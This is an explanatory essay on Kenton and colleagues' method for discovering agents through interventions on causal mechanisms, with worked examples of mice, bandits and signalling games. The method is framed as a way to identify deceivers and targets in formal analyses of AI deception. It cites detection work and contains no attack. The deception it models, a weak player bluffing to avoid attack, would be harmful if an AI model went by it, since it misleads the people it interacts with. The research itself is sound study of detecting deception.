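# Finding agents by testing how causal mechanisms respond, and what this decides about deceivers and targets

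## Why a rule for finding agents is needed

In the formal study of games and artificial intelligence, deception occurs when one agent, the deceiver, intentionally causes another agent, the target, to hold a false belief. Only an agent can have an intention, and the false belief must belong to someone, so formally deciding whether a system deceives requires first identifying the agents in it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this by experiment. The experimenter changes what an action leads to, lets the system learn of the change, and checks whether the rule that determines the action also changes.

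Until then, modellers had mostly drawn up the list of agents themselves, often without much justification, according to Kenton and colleagues. This does little harm in an economics textbook, where the firms and consumers are already labelled as agents. It is riskier with people, who make their own choices in some settings and serve as someone else's tool in others, and with machine-learning systems whose goal-directed behaviour emerges from several parts that are not agents on their own. A forum post by the paper's first author, zac_kenton (2022), also titled *Discovering Agents*, describes a case that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts the reward of each action and the actor follows the prediction. If the modeller treats the critic as the only agent, a standard analysis of incentives leads to the wrong conclusion that the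 system is not trying to influence its reward. The same mistake in an analysis of deception could leave out the deceiver or the target.

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, starts with the more basic question of which regions of space and time make up a single entity. He adopts the view from earlier literature that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, and points out that nobody can attribute a series of actions to an entity until this question is settled. His measure picks out patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable, a property that soap bubbles also have. He then defines action and perception but leaves goals aside. Kenton and colleagues instead take the variables as given and look for the goals.

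### Causal models and causal games

In a structural causal model, each "endogenous" variable has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and random noise. The noise comes from "exogenous" variables, which nobody observes. In the smallest example in *Discovering Agents*, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares on icy ground. It heads left or right (*D*), ends up on one side or the other (*X*), and either gets cheese (*U* = 1) or does not (*U* = 0). *X* equals *D* with probability 0.75; otherwise the mouse slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another when the first appears in the second's equation, so the graph for this example is *D* → *X* → *U*.

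An intervention replaces equations. The do-intervention do(*X* = right) replaces the equation for *X* with a constant, as if someone had put the mouse on the right-hand square. The chance of cheese is then 0.9 whichever way the mouse was heading. A soft intervention replaces the equation with a different function, which can still depend on *D*. For example, grit on the ice might raise the mouse's chance of landing where it meant to from 0.75 to 0.95.

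A causal game is a model of the same kind with chance, decision and utility variables. Chance and utility variables keep their equations, but a decision variable has no equation until an agent supplies one. That equation is called a decision rule, and it can depend only on the variables with arrows into the decision. An agent's policy is the set of its decision rules, and its utility is the sum of its utility variables. The mouse is the only agent in its game. Its expected utility is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right and 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 if it goes left, so its optimal decision rule is to go right.

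With two agents, the best policy for each depends on what the other does. A policy is a best response if no alternative would do better for its agent against the other agents' policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response. A subgame-perfect equilibrium also requires the policies to be best responses in every part of the game that could be played as a separate game, including parts that the agents never reach.

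An example in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) shows why this matters for deception. Player S knows whether it is strong or weak, and has a low probability of being weak. S either defends or retreats, and player T sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. In equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. T does not benefit from attacking a defender who is probably strong, and a weak S would be attacked if it retreated. A weak S that defends therefore looks like a clear example of a deceiver.

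A modeller could instead draw T as a chance variable whose equation is "attack if and only if S retreats". The arrows between the variables and all the probabilities would stay the same, but the game would no longer have a target. As long as nobody disturbs the set-up, no amount of observation can distinguish the two models. Their predictions differ when the consequences of attacking change, because a T that chooses would then choose differently.

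### Adaptation as the mark of an agent

Kenton and colleagues use that difference to define agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a ...". The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons. If an agent's reason for an action is the outcome it expects, then the action should change when the agent knows that the outcome has changed.

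Their example of an agent is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. Suppose the firm sells 100 − *bp* units at price *p* and production costs nothing. Profit is then *p*(100 − *bp*), which peaks at *p* = 50/*b*, so the best price is 50 when *b* = 1. If customers become twice as sensitive to price (*b* = 2) and the firm finds out, it will cut the price to 25. The contrasting example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, just as the firm's price is optimal for profit. But the rock fits by accident, which becomes clear only when the pipe changes, because the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

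The same test applies to player T. If T is an agent and learns that weak players have become common, it will start attacking defenders too, whereas a tripwire set off by retreats will still respond only to retreats.

The condition that the system must know of the change is important because a firm that never hears about its customers' new tastes keeps the old price and would look like the rock. Any experiment therefore has to give the system a chance to learn of the change. The abstract of the 2023 journal version, republished in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), adds a qualification missing from the 2022 abstract: the method discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". A different set of variables can yield different agents. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* nevertheless takes its notion of an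 agent from this definition, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses it as the basis for what it calls functional agency.

### The intentional stance and optimising systems

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the intentional stance as a way of predicting what something will do. We treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. On this account, anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense. The strategy works on people almost all the time, on most mammals, on chess computers and, to a small extent, on thermostats.

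Dennett saw that this could make everything count as an agent. The lectern in his lecture room behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He answers that the stance yields no predictions about the lectern that we did not already have. This excludes the lectern, but it relies on what the observer already knew, and Dennett was uneasy about making belief depend on the observer. He argues that Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone would still miss the objective fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order for shares.

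Dennett's discussion of thermostats in *True Believers* comes close to the adaptation test. A simple thermostat could regulate a water tank or a train's speed as easily as a room's temperature. One with eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel can't be moved to another task so easily, because it will detect the change in its environment and adjust. Dennett treats this responsiveness as a sign of rich beliefs. Kenton and colleagues, who allow that their definition can be read as an elaboration of the intentional stance, use it as the criterion for being an agent.

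In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) starts without assuming any agents. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. A team of builders with their materials qualifies because they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A tree also qualifies, and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies weakly. A bottle cap that keeps water in does not qualify, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle does not tend to return.

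Flint's definition applies to the whole closed system, and he thinks the question of which part does the optimising often has no answer. In a tree, for example, no part optimises the rest. This makes it hard to identify a deceiver using the definition. If a swindler and a victim are shut in a room with the victim's savings, the room as a whole tends towards a state in which the swindler has the money, even when disturbed, but this tendency doesn't show who deceived whom. Flint notes that a small change to a robot's memory can give the robot a new target, while a ball in a valley has no part that can be changed in this way. One might therefore hope to locate the agent by looking for such a part. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this would pick out decisions in a causal graph, because intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome.

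### The compression test

The closest rival to the adaptation test is also a formal version of Dennett's idea. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of describing a system's recorded inputs and outputs. A "device" description maps the history of inputs and outputs directly to the next output. An "agent" description specifies a goal and predicts the actions that best serve it in the environment, with some rate of error.

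Each side is a weighted mixture of many candidates. For devices, one option is to give a description that takes ℓ bits to write down the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that short descriptions count for more. For agents, the observer works out the best actions for each goal and averages over goals and over error rates. Let *M_d* and *M_g* be the probabilities that the device mixture and the agent mixture assign to the recorded outputs. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

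P(agent | record) = *M_g* / (*M_d* + *M_g*).

The negative logarithm of a probability is the length of an efficient code for the data, so the description with the higher probability compresses the behaviour more.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture had four goals, one for each balloon. A device's move depended on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move, which makes 24 situations and about 10^14 possible deterministic devices. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each description's probability, so lower is better.

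| What the triangle did | Cost as device | Cost as agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, with probability 0.92 |

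The gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon amounts to odds of roughly 940 to one. The detour to the blue balloon shows that a clumsy agent can still be classed as an agent. In a further run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Described as an agent with a fixed goal, it scored 92.14, far worse than the 64.49 it scored as a device. When the observer allowed for goals that switch, the agent score fell to 30.30, and the triangle was classed as an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions, and they subtitle their paper "A Relative Definition of Agency".

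### Two objections, and what can be said for compression

Kenton and colleagues object that the test fails for very simple choices. If a system only decides one binary variable, the description of its policy is already about as short as it can be, so naming a goal cannot shorten it. The formulas that Orseau and colleagues used for the grid show the same problem. If a mouse has nothing to observe and goes right *n* times out of *n*, the device mixture and the agent mixture both give this record probability 1/(*n* + 1), so the probability that the mouse is an agent stays at one half however long the experiment runs.

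The objection weakens once the situation varies. Suppose the mouse can see where the cheese is and walks towards it, *n* times on each side. A device needs a separate habit for each side, so the record has probability 1/(*n* + 1)². An agent needs only the goal "cheese" for both sides, which leaves one error rate to learn, so the record has probability 1/(2*n* + 1). After ten trials on each side, the odds favour an agent by nearly six to one. This evidence is modest, but the mouse still has only two options.

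Their other objection is that the compression test is based only on what the system actually does, so something that is optimal by accident, like the rock, may pass for an agent. The principle is right, but the rock is a weak example. Its behaviour can be described as "stays where it is", which is as short as any goal one could ascribe to it, and Orseau and colleagues themselves treat a falling stone as something to explain with plain physics. A system could pass by luck only if it matched some goal over a long and varied record, which is improbable.

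A system that some other process has fitted to a goal does pass the intentional-stance test. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, which plays at a high level even without search. They regard it as strongly inviting the intentional stance, since a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, and "it wants to win at go" is far shorter. Yet if the rules changed so that the loser won, the trained network would go on playing the old moves, so by the adaptation test it is, taken alone, closer to the rock. The intentional stance is more useful for predicting the network's next move, but working out who is trying to mislead whom requires knowing what the moves respond to, which is what the adaptation test checks.

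Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, later worked on a predictive measure. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a policy by how much better a goal predicts it than uniform random choice does. A mouse that sees the cheese and approaches it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always approaches it scores 0.69 (ln 2), the maximum for one binary decision. Using random choice instead of a device as the baseline removes the problem with binary choices, but the problem with accidents remains because a uniquely optimal policy gets the top score whatever produced it.

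MacDermott and colleagues also criticize the 2022 method because it sorts systems only into agents and non-agents, with no degrees, and because someone has to label by hand which variables are "mechanisms", the rules by which other variables get their values. Ryan Carey had raised the labeling problem in a comment on zac_kenton's post. He wrote that the definition works well on a model that is already divided this way, but that physical systems don't come divided, and he doubted that there is an objectively right answer to whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt conceded that the formalism relies on the division, but replied that a game played many times provides a natural one, using only the variables of the single rounds.

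## Mechanism variables and two kinds of intervention

To test whether a rule responds to its consequences, we need a model in which the rule is itself a variable. Kenton and colleagues use a *mechanised* structural causal model, which has two kinds of variable. An object-level variable represents something that happens in a single run of the system, such as the direction the mouse takes. A mechanism variable, written with a tilde, represents the rule that produces that outcome. Every object-level variable *V* has exactly one mechanism variable *Ṽ* among its causes, and *Ṽ* specifies how *V* depends on its object-level causes.

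In the mouse example, the object-level variables are the heading *D*, the position *X* and the cheese *U*. The mechanism variables are *D̃*, the mouse's decision rule; *X̃*, the probability *p* that the mouse lands where it was heading; and *Ũ*, the probability *q* that the cheese is on the right. The graph over all six variables has three kinds of edge.

| Kind of edge | What it connects | In the mouse example |
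|---|---|---|
| Object-level | Two object-level variables | *D* → *X*, *X* → *U* |
| Functional | A mechanism and the variable it controls | *D̃* → *D*, *X̃* → *X*, *Ũ* → *U* |
| Mechanism | Two mechanisms | *X̃* → *D̃*, *Ũ* → *D̃* |

No edge runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism, so nothing that happens during a run can change the rules for that run.

The mechanism edges follow from calculating the mouse's best choice. Heading right instead of left changes its chance of cheese by (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9 this is 0.4, the gap between the 0.70 and 0.30 calculated earlier, so the mouse heads right. If either probability drops below one half while the other stays the same, the product becomes negative and the best rule becomes "go left". Changing the mouse's rule does not change the ice or the cheese, so no arrow runs from *D̃* to *X̃* or *Ũ*.

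Mechanism edges are allowed to form cycles, unlike object-level edges. In the game between the strong-or-weak player S and the potential attacker T, the best rule for S depends on when T attacks, and the best rule for T depends on which kinds of S defend, so arrows run both ways between their decision rules. A cycle like this can have no solution, or it can have several, just as two drivers who want to avoid each other can both keep left or both keep right. Kenton and colleagues assume that there is exactly one solution under every intervention, which is restrictive because many games have several equilibria.

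### From regime indicators to mechanised games

Statisticians had already put rules into causal graphs, mostly to work out the effects of treatments and policies. In 2002 Philip Dawid described a graph in which each variable has an extra parent, a parameter variable that determines its distribution. According to Kenton and colleagues, he acknowledged that the parameter variables could be linked but did not consider such links.

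The regime indicator is a related device, a node that shows whether and how an experimenter is intervening on a variable. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) credits it to Dawid and traces the idea to the computer scientist Judea Pearl in 1993. In the "idle" regime, nobody intervenes (*Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans*, 2012). The indicator has no probability distribution because the experimenter chooses its value. In *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024), Dawid still suggests that a graph with such indicators is the cleanest way to represent a causal problem.

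Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, use the indicator σ_X for both do-interventions and soft interventions on *X*. One of their examples is a policy that cuts smoking among people under 21 by 90%. This soft intervention multiplies each young person's probability of smoking by 0.1, whereas do(*X* = 0) would mean that nobody smokes. Their calculus helps determine when existing data are enough to calculate the policy's effect on lung cancer.

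The calculation relies on every other variable keeping its function. This is reasonable for the biology of cancer, but it might not hold if the graph also included the price of cigarettes. A tobacco company that learned of the policy might well change how it sets its prices. A regime indicator would not show this change, because its only arrow goes to the variable under intervention. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) still uses a regime indicator.

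The missing arrows appear in the mechanised games of *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). Each decision has a decision rule variable, and every other variable has a parameter variable. Arrows can run into a decision rule from any other mechanism, because agents choose their rules in light of the game's parameters and one another's rules. For each setting of those other mechanisms, a "rationality relation" lists the rules an agent might adopt, such as all its best responses. Since there can be more than one such rule, the answer to a question about the game is a set with an entry for each equilibrium.

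In these games, the modeller labels the decisions and utilities in advance, and only decision rules can respond to other mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues, who built on this framework before it was published, remove the labels. Any mechanism may then respond to any other, and the experimenter has to find out which ones do.

### Interventions before and after agents choose their policies

Once rules are variables, an experimenter can intervene on a rule or on the variable it governs. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference with a job market. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm then uses an automated system to decide whether to hire the worker, and the system's only input is whether the worker has a degree. Getting the job raises the worker's payoff by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and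 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

This game has several equilibria. In one, nobody goes to university and the system hires everyone without a degree. Its rule for graduates can be anything, because no graduates apply. In another, everyone goes to university and the system hires all graduates.

Now suppose someone forces the worker to go to university without the hiring system's knowledge. This is a *post-policy* intervention because the agents have already settled on their policies and cannot adjust them. Getting the degree lowers the worker's utility by 1.5 on average. If the system's rule is to reject graduates, the worker gets no job and has an expected utility of −1.5. If the rule is to hire them, the worker's expected utility is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

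A *pre-policy* intervention happens before the agents choose, and they know about it. If the hiring system learns that every worker must go to university, a degree is no evidence of who works hard. Hiring a graduate is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 to the firm, compared with −0.5 for a rejection. The system therefore hires all graduates, and the worker's expected payoff is 3.5. Hammond and colleagues' own example is a lottery that sends half of all workers to university. The system again hires everyone, which gives the worker an expected payoff of 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

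A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, and a post-policy intervention changes an object-level variable. A change to a mechanism travels along the mechanism edges to the decision rules, while a change to an object-level variable affects only what comes after it in the same run. Kenton and colleagues also describe a post-policy intervention as a change to a mechanism whose effect is confined to the variable it controls. The two kinds of intervention differ in what agents know when they choose their policies, not in whether the altered event comes early or late in the game.

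Hammond and colleagues remark that the two kinds of intervention are essentially equivalent when there is only one agent and its decision rules do not depend on each other in a cycle. This is true if the experimenter overrides the mouse's own heading, since no other mechanism responds to *D̃*. The important case for detecting agents, however, is when the experimenter changes where the cheese is. The two kinds of intervention then differ, because the mouse adapts only if it knows about the change.

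An experiment can show that T is a potential target of deception only if it changes a mechanism. If the experimenter forces S to retreat in a single run, T attacks, and if S is forced to defend, T holds back. T responds this way whether it is an agent or a tripwire, because an object-level intervention leaves T's rule unchanged. The earlier test, in which T learns that weak players have become common, can distinguish an agent from a tripwire because it changes a mechanism.

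### Measuring and changing a rule through repeated play

Nobody can see a decision rule directly, so Kenton and colleagues explain mechanism variables in terms of repeated play. Suppose an experimenter repeatedly returns the mouse to the middle square, and the mouse can adapt its rule only from earlier episodes. The experimenter measures a mechanism by watching many episodes after the mouse has stopped learning. An exact measurement would take infinitely many episodes, but with 400, the estimate of a cheese probability of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.015.

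A mechanism intervention is a change the experimenter makes in every episode. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the mouse gradually learns to go left, and its chance of getting the cheese returns to 0.70. An object-level intervention is a change the experimenter makes in one episode, after the mouse has finished learning. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 10% for that episode alone, the mouse still heads right, and its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.30.

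A mouse that could smell the cheese before moving might turn left even in that one episode, but this wouldn't make the change a mechanism intervention. The modeller would have to add the cheese's location or smell as an object-level variable with an arrow into *D*. The mouse would still follow the same rule, "go towards the smell", with a different input. The distinction depends on whether the rule changes, because behaviour can also change when only the input does.

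Observation alone can also leave part of a rule unmeasured. In the job-market equilibrium where nobody goes to university, watching the hiring system for years would not show how it treats graduates. Sending a few workers to university in isolated runs would show this without causing the system to adapt. Object-level interventions are therefore useful for measuring a rule, even though they can't show what the rule responds to.

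People often don't need repetition, because an experimenter can tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed. For systems that learn by trial and error, the experimenter has to decide how long to wait. If the rule changes after the intervention, and nothing else has changed, the experimenter has found an arrow. A negative result is weaker, because the system may be unable to adapt or may need more episodes.

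### How two rounds of a bandit become one graph

A repeated game has many copies of each variable, while the mechanised graph has only one. Kenton and colleagues show how to get from one to the other with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses one of several options, or "arms" (*X*), and receives a reward (*U*). Two rounds are enough:

1. Draw the two rounds side by side, as *X*¹ → *U*¹ and *X*² → *U*².
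2. Add a mechanism for each of the four variables. The algorithm's rule in round two depends on which arm it chose in round one and what it received, so arrows run from *X*¹ and *U*¹ to *X̃*². This is not yet a mechanised model, because object-level variables have arrows into a mechanism.
3. Marginalise out *X*¹ and *U*¹. This means removing them from the graph while keeping any influence that passed through them. The path *Ũ*¹ → *U*¹ → *X̃*² becomes a direct arrow, *Ũ*¹ → *X̃*².
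4. Merge *X̃*¹ and *X̃*² into one node, *X̃*, and merge *Ũ*¹ and *Ũ*² into *Ũ*. To observe *X̃* is to observe the rule in round two, but to intervene on it is to set the rule in both rounds.

The result has the object-level edge *X* → *U*, the functional edges *X̃* → *X* and *Ũ* → *U*, and the mechanism edge *Ũ* → *X̃*. The mechanism edge is also a terminal edge, which marks a variable as valued for its own sake. The first rule can influence the second through the arm chosen in round one, so after merging there would be an arrow from *X̃* to itself. The formalism doesn't allow such loops, and this one would have no effect under an intervention that sets both rules at once.

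A simple algorithm shows what the merged arrow means. Suppose arm A pays out with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.3. The algorithm picks an arm at random in round one, then keeps it after a win and switches after a loss. The probability that it chooses A in round two is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75,

where the first term covers a win on A and the second a loss on B. Now swap the two payout probabilities.

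| When the payouts are swapped | Chance of choosing A in round two | Chance of a reward in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| In both rounds | 0.25 | 0.675 |
| In round two only | 0.75 | 0.425 |

Swapping the payouts in both rounds is an intervention on *Ũ*, and the algorithm's rule responds. Swapping them in round two alone is an object-level intervention, which comes too late to affect the rule and only reduces the reward. This is why step 4 treats observing and intervening differently. The experimenter has to make the change early enough for the system to learn from it, then give the system time to learn before measuring the rule.

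The derivation also explains why the arrow between the mechanisms in these graphs runs from the reward's to the choice's, even though the reward comes after the choice. Kenton and colleagues connect this to the researcher Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past. In the bandit, no influence travels backwards in time. The rewards of round one shape the rule for round two, and the arrow appears to point backwards only because merging the rounds removes the difference between them. An agent that plans can get the same result without earlier rounds if it has a model of its actions' consequences.

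### Why agents break the independence of mechanisms

Most causal modelling assumes that there are no arrows between mechanisms. The independent causal mechanisms principle, as Kenton and colleagues state it, makes two claims:

- changing the mechanism of one variable does not change the mechanism of any other;
- knowing one mechanism provides no knowledge of any other.

The standard example is altitude and temperature. Some countries have more high land than others, but altitude affects air temperature by the same physical law everywhere. You would learn nothing more about that law from finding out that a country is mountainous, and levelling the mountains would not change it. Researchers in causal machine learning rely heavily on the principle, for example to infer from data which of two variables causes the other.

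The mouse is a counterexample to both claims. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule, which contradicts the first. The second fails because anyone who knows that the mouse usually lands where it intends to, and sees that it has learned to go right, can infer that the cheese is more often on the right. Similarly, if player T is a rational agent that leaves defenders alone, we can infer that weak defenders are rare enough that attacking would be worse on average than not attacking.

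Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle of independent mechanisms fails for an agent's decision rule and for any mechanism that influences the agent's choice of rule. They expect this to affect sociological data and data from reinforcement-learning agents that are still in training. Such data cause errors in methods that assume the principle, but methods that look for agents rely on its failure as evidence, because adapting a decision rule to other mechanisms is what distinguishes an agent.

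The second claim can fail even when there is no agent. If a factory calibrates two thermometers against the same faulty standard, the error of one can be used to predict the error of the other. Recalibrating one does not affect the other, so the first claim still holds and there is no arrow between their mechanisms. A correlation between mechanisms is therefore not enough to establish an arrow, and the experimenter has to change one mechanism and see whether the other changes. Even a mechanism that responds may not belong to a decision. When engineers fit a model of users' clicks to fresh data, for instance, its predictions change with the users' behaviour. Finding agents therefore requires a further test of why a mechanism responds.

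## Testing which mechanisms respond to which

Kenton and colleagues test why a mechanism responds in the last two steps of their Algorithm 1. The algorithm needs the results of interventions on every variable, object-level and mechanism alike, and has five steps:

1. Find every arrow in the graph by leave-one-out discovery, which tests the variables two at a time.
2. Sort the arrows into object-level, functional and mechanism edges.
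3. Stop with an error if an arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism, or if an object-level variable has more or fewer than one mechanism pointing to it.
4. Take each mechanism edge *W̃* → *Ṽ* in turn. Label it terminal if *Ṽ* still responds to *W̃* when *W*'s children ignore *W*. (The children of a variable are the object-level variables it has arrows to.)
5. Remove the label if *Ṽ* still responds to *W̃* when *V*'s children ignore *V*.

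Step 3 checks the modeller's division of the variables. The two-round bandit would fail it before the merging of rounds.

### Leave-one-out discovery

To find out whether an arrow runs from *W* to *V*, the experimenter sets every other variable to a fixed value, changes *W* and watches *V*. Let *Y* stand for all the variables except *V* and *W*. There is an arrow if, for some setting *y* and some pair of values *w* and *w′*,

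P(*V* | do(*Y* = *y*, *W* = *w*)) ≠ P(*V* | do(*Y* = *y*, *W* = *w′*)).

When all other variables are held fixed, *W* cannot affect *V* through an intermediary, so any difference in *V* must come from a direct arrow from *W* to *V*. The method also works when mechanisms form a cycle, because holding the other variables fixed breaks the loop. Kenton and colleagues prove the method correct in one line, since the procedure is more or less an experimental version of the definition of a causal graph.

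The mouse has six variables and therefore 30 ordered pairs. Recall that *p* is the probability that it lands where it was heading and *q* is the probability that the cheese is on the right. These are some of the tests:

| Pair | Held fixed | Change | Result | Arrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* → *X* | *p* = 0.75 | Heading from left to right | Chance of landing on the right rises from 0.25 to 0.75 | Yes |
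| *D* → *U* | *X* = right, *q* = 0.9 | Heading from left to right | Chance of cheese stays at 0.9 | No |
| *X* → *U* | *q* = 0.9 | Position from left to right | Chance of cheese rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | Yes |
| *X̃* → *D̃* | *q* = 0.9 | *p* from 0.75 to 0.25 | Rule changes from "go right" to "go left" | Yes |
| *Ũ* → *D̃* | *p* = 0.75 | *q* from 0.9 to 0.1 | Rule changes from "go right" to "go left" | Yes |
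| *D̃* → *Ũ* | *p* = 0.75 | Rule from "go right" to "go left" | *q* stays where it was | No |

The heading affects the mouse's chance of getting cheese only through the mouse's position, so the second test detects no arrow. The 30 tests together detect seven arrows: two object-level edges, three functional edges and the two mechanism edges into *D̃*.

The test gives an arrow *Ũ* → *D̃* because the mouse learns to switch sides when *q* drops to 0.1. Going right then leads to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30 and going left with probability 0.70, the reverse of the earlier figures.

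A smaller change would not have revealed the arrow. At *q* = 0.6, going right still finds the cheese with probability 0.55, so the best rule stays the same. The experimenter would also miss the arrow by holding *p* at 0.5, because the mouse then lands on either side with equal probability whatever it does. The experimenter can therefore establish an arrow from one setting in which the response appears, but has to try every setting to rule one out.

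While the experimenter varies *q* and watches the mouse's rule, leave-one-out discovery also fixes the mouse's heading. The experimenter can still read the rule from other episodes, because fixing the heading is an object-level intervention and affects only one episode.

### Is the variable valued for its own sake?

Both the ice and the cheese influence the mouse's rule, but the mouse cares about slipping only because slipping affects whether it eats. Step 4 detects this by breaking the connection between a variable and its effects.

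The tool for this is a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable ignores its object-level causes. In symbols, an intervention *ṽ* on *Ṽ* is structural if

P(*V* | parents of *V*, do(*Ṽ* = *ṽ*)) = P(*V* | do(*Ṽ* = *ṽ*)).

In the mouse example, setting *q* = 0.5 is a structural intervention on *U*. The cheese is then equally likely to be on either side, so the mouse's position does not affect its chance of eating. Setting *p* = 0.5 is a structural intervention on *X*, because the mouse's heading no longer affects where it ends up. The experimenter could also hold the mouse in the right-hand square, or feed it wherever it stands.

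The mouse has to know about the cut. Otherwise, the response would seem to persist only because the mouse had no chance to take the cut into account. Kenton and colleagues therefore make the cuts by changing mechanisms rather than forcing variables.

The edge *Ũ* → *D̃* passes step 4 without a new experiment. *U* has no children, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds when the cheese moves. For *X̃* → *D̃*, the experimenter must cut *U* off from *X*. With *q* at 0.5, the mouse then finds the cheese half the time whichever way it goes, whether *p* is 0.75 or 0.25. It has no reason to change its rule when the ice changes, so the response disappears and the edge gets no terminal label.

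The result would be different for a mouse that also liked the right-hand square because it was warm. Even if its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, this mouse would still head right when *p* = 0.75. At *p* = 0.25 it would head left, because slipping would then take it to the warm square three times out of four. Its response to the ice would remain after the cut, so *X̃* → *D̃* would get a terminal label, because position would matter to this mouse for its own sake as well as a way to get cheese.

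### Does the mechanism respond because of its consequences?

Step 5 cuts at the other end of the edge. If the mouse's rule responds to the cheese because of the heading's effects, the response should stop once the heading has no effects. The experimenter makes *X* independent of *D* and moves the cheese again. With *p* at 0.5, the mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.50 in either direction, whatever the value of *q*. If the mouse is bolted to the right-hand square, it finds the cheese with probability 0.9 before the move and 0.1 after, whichever direction it chooses. The mouse has no reason to change its rule in either case, so the response vanishes and *Ũ* → *D̃* keeps its label.

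| Edge | Step 4: cut *W* off from its children | Step 5: cut *V* off from its children | Terminal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ũ* → *D̃* | Nothing to cut, response survives | Response vanishes | Yes |
| *X̃* → *D̃* | Response vanishes | Response vanishes | No |

An edge is terminal only if the response remains after the first cut and disappears after the second. The edge from the ice to the mouse's rule passes step 5 but fails step 4, so it is not terminal.

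Step 5 is needed for cases like the model of users' clicks that engineers refit to fresh data. Suppose that *W* is the users' reaction to what they see, *V* is the predicted number of clicks, and neither has children in the graph. There is nothing to cut in either step, so the model still responds to the users in both. Step 4 therefore labels the edge terminal, and step 5 removes the label. Nothing that the model's predictions lead to in the graph causes them to change, so they are not a decision.

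A real learner can also fail at step 5, in a way that the mouse does not. Suppose the bandit algorithm that keeps its arm after a win and switches after a loss always starts with arm A instead of starting at random. If A pays out with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3, it chooses A in round two with probability 0.8. Swapping the payouts lowers this probability to 0.3, so the algorithm does learn from its rewards.

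If the reward no longer depends on the choice, both arms give a reward with the same probability *r*. The algorithm wins with A in round one with probability *r*, so it chooses A in round two with probability *r*. When the experimenter lowers *r* from 0.8 to 0.3, the probability of choosing A falls by the same amount, even though the choice no longer affects the reward. Because the response survives the cut, the edge loses its terminal label, and the method misses an algorithm that adapts to rewards. The version with a random start passes, because it chooses A with probability 0.5*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*) = 0.5 for every *r*.

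Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that an agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good rules and always picks the first, so it never switches without a reason. Few learning algorithms are guaranteed to do this. An experimenter who tests one should randomise its starting point and be suspicious of a negative result from step 5, since it may reflect only what the learner does when its choice makes no difference.

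### What the procedure costs

A reader of the forum post by Kenton and colleagues asked how much work the method would take to implement. Kenton replied that he had not considered it in great detail, but thought causal discovery would take O(*N*²) time for *N* variables, so doubling the number of variables would roughly quadruple the time.

This is right as a count of the pairs, of which there are *N*(*N* − 1). But leave-one-out discovery tests each pair under every joint setting of the other *N* − 2 variables. If every variable had only two values, there would be 2^(*N*−2) settings for each pair:

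| Object-level variables | All variables (*N*) | Ordered pairs | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 480 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | 23,040 |
| 10 | 20 | 380 | about 100 million |

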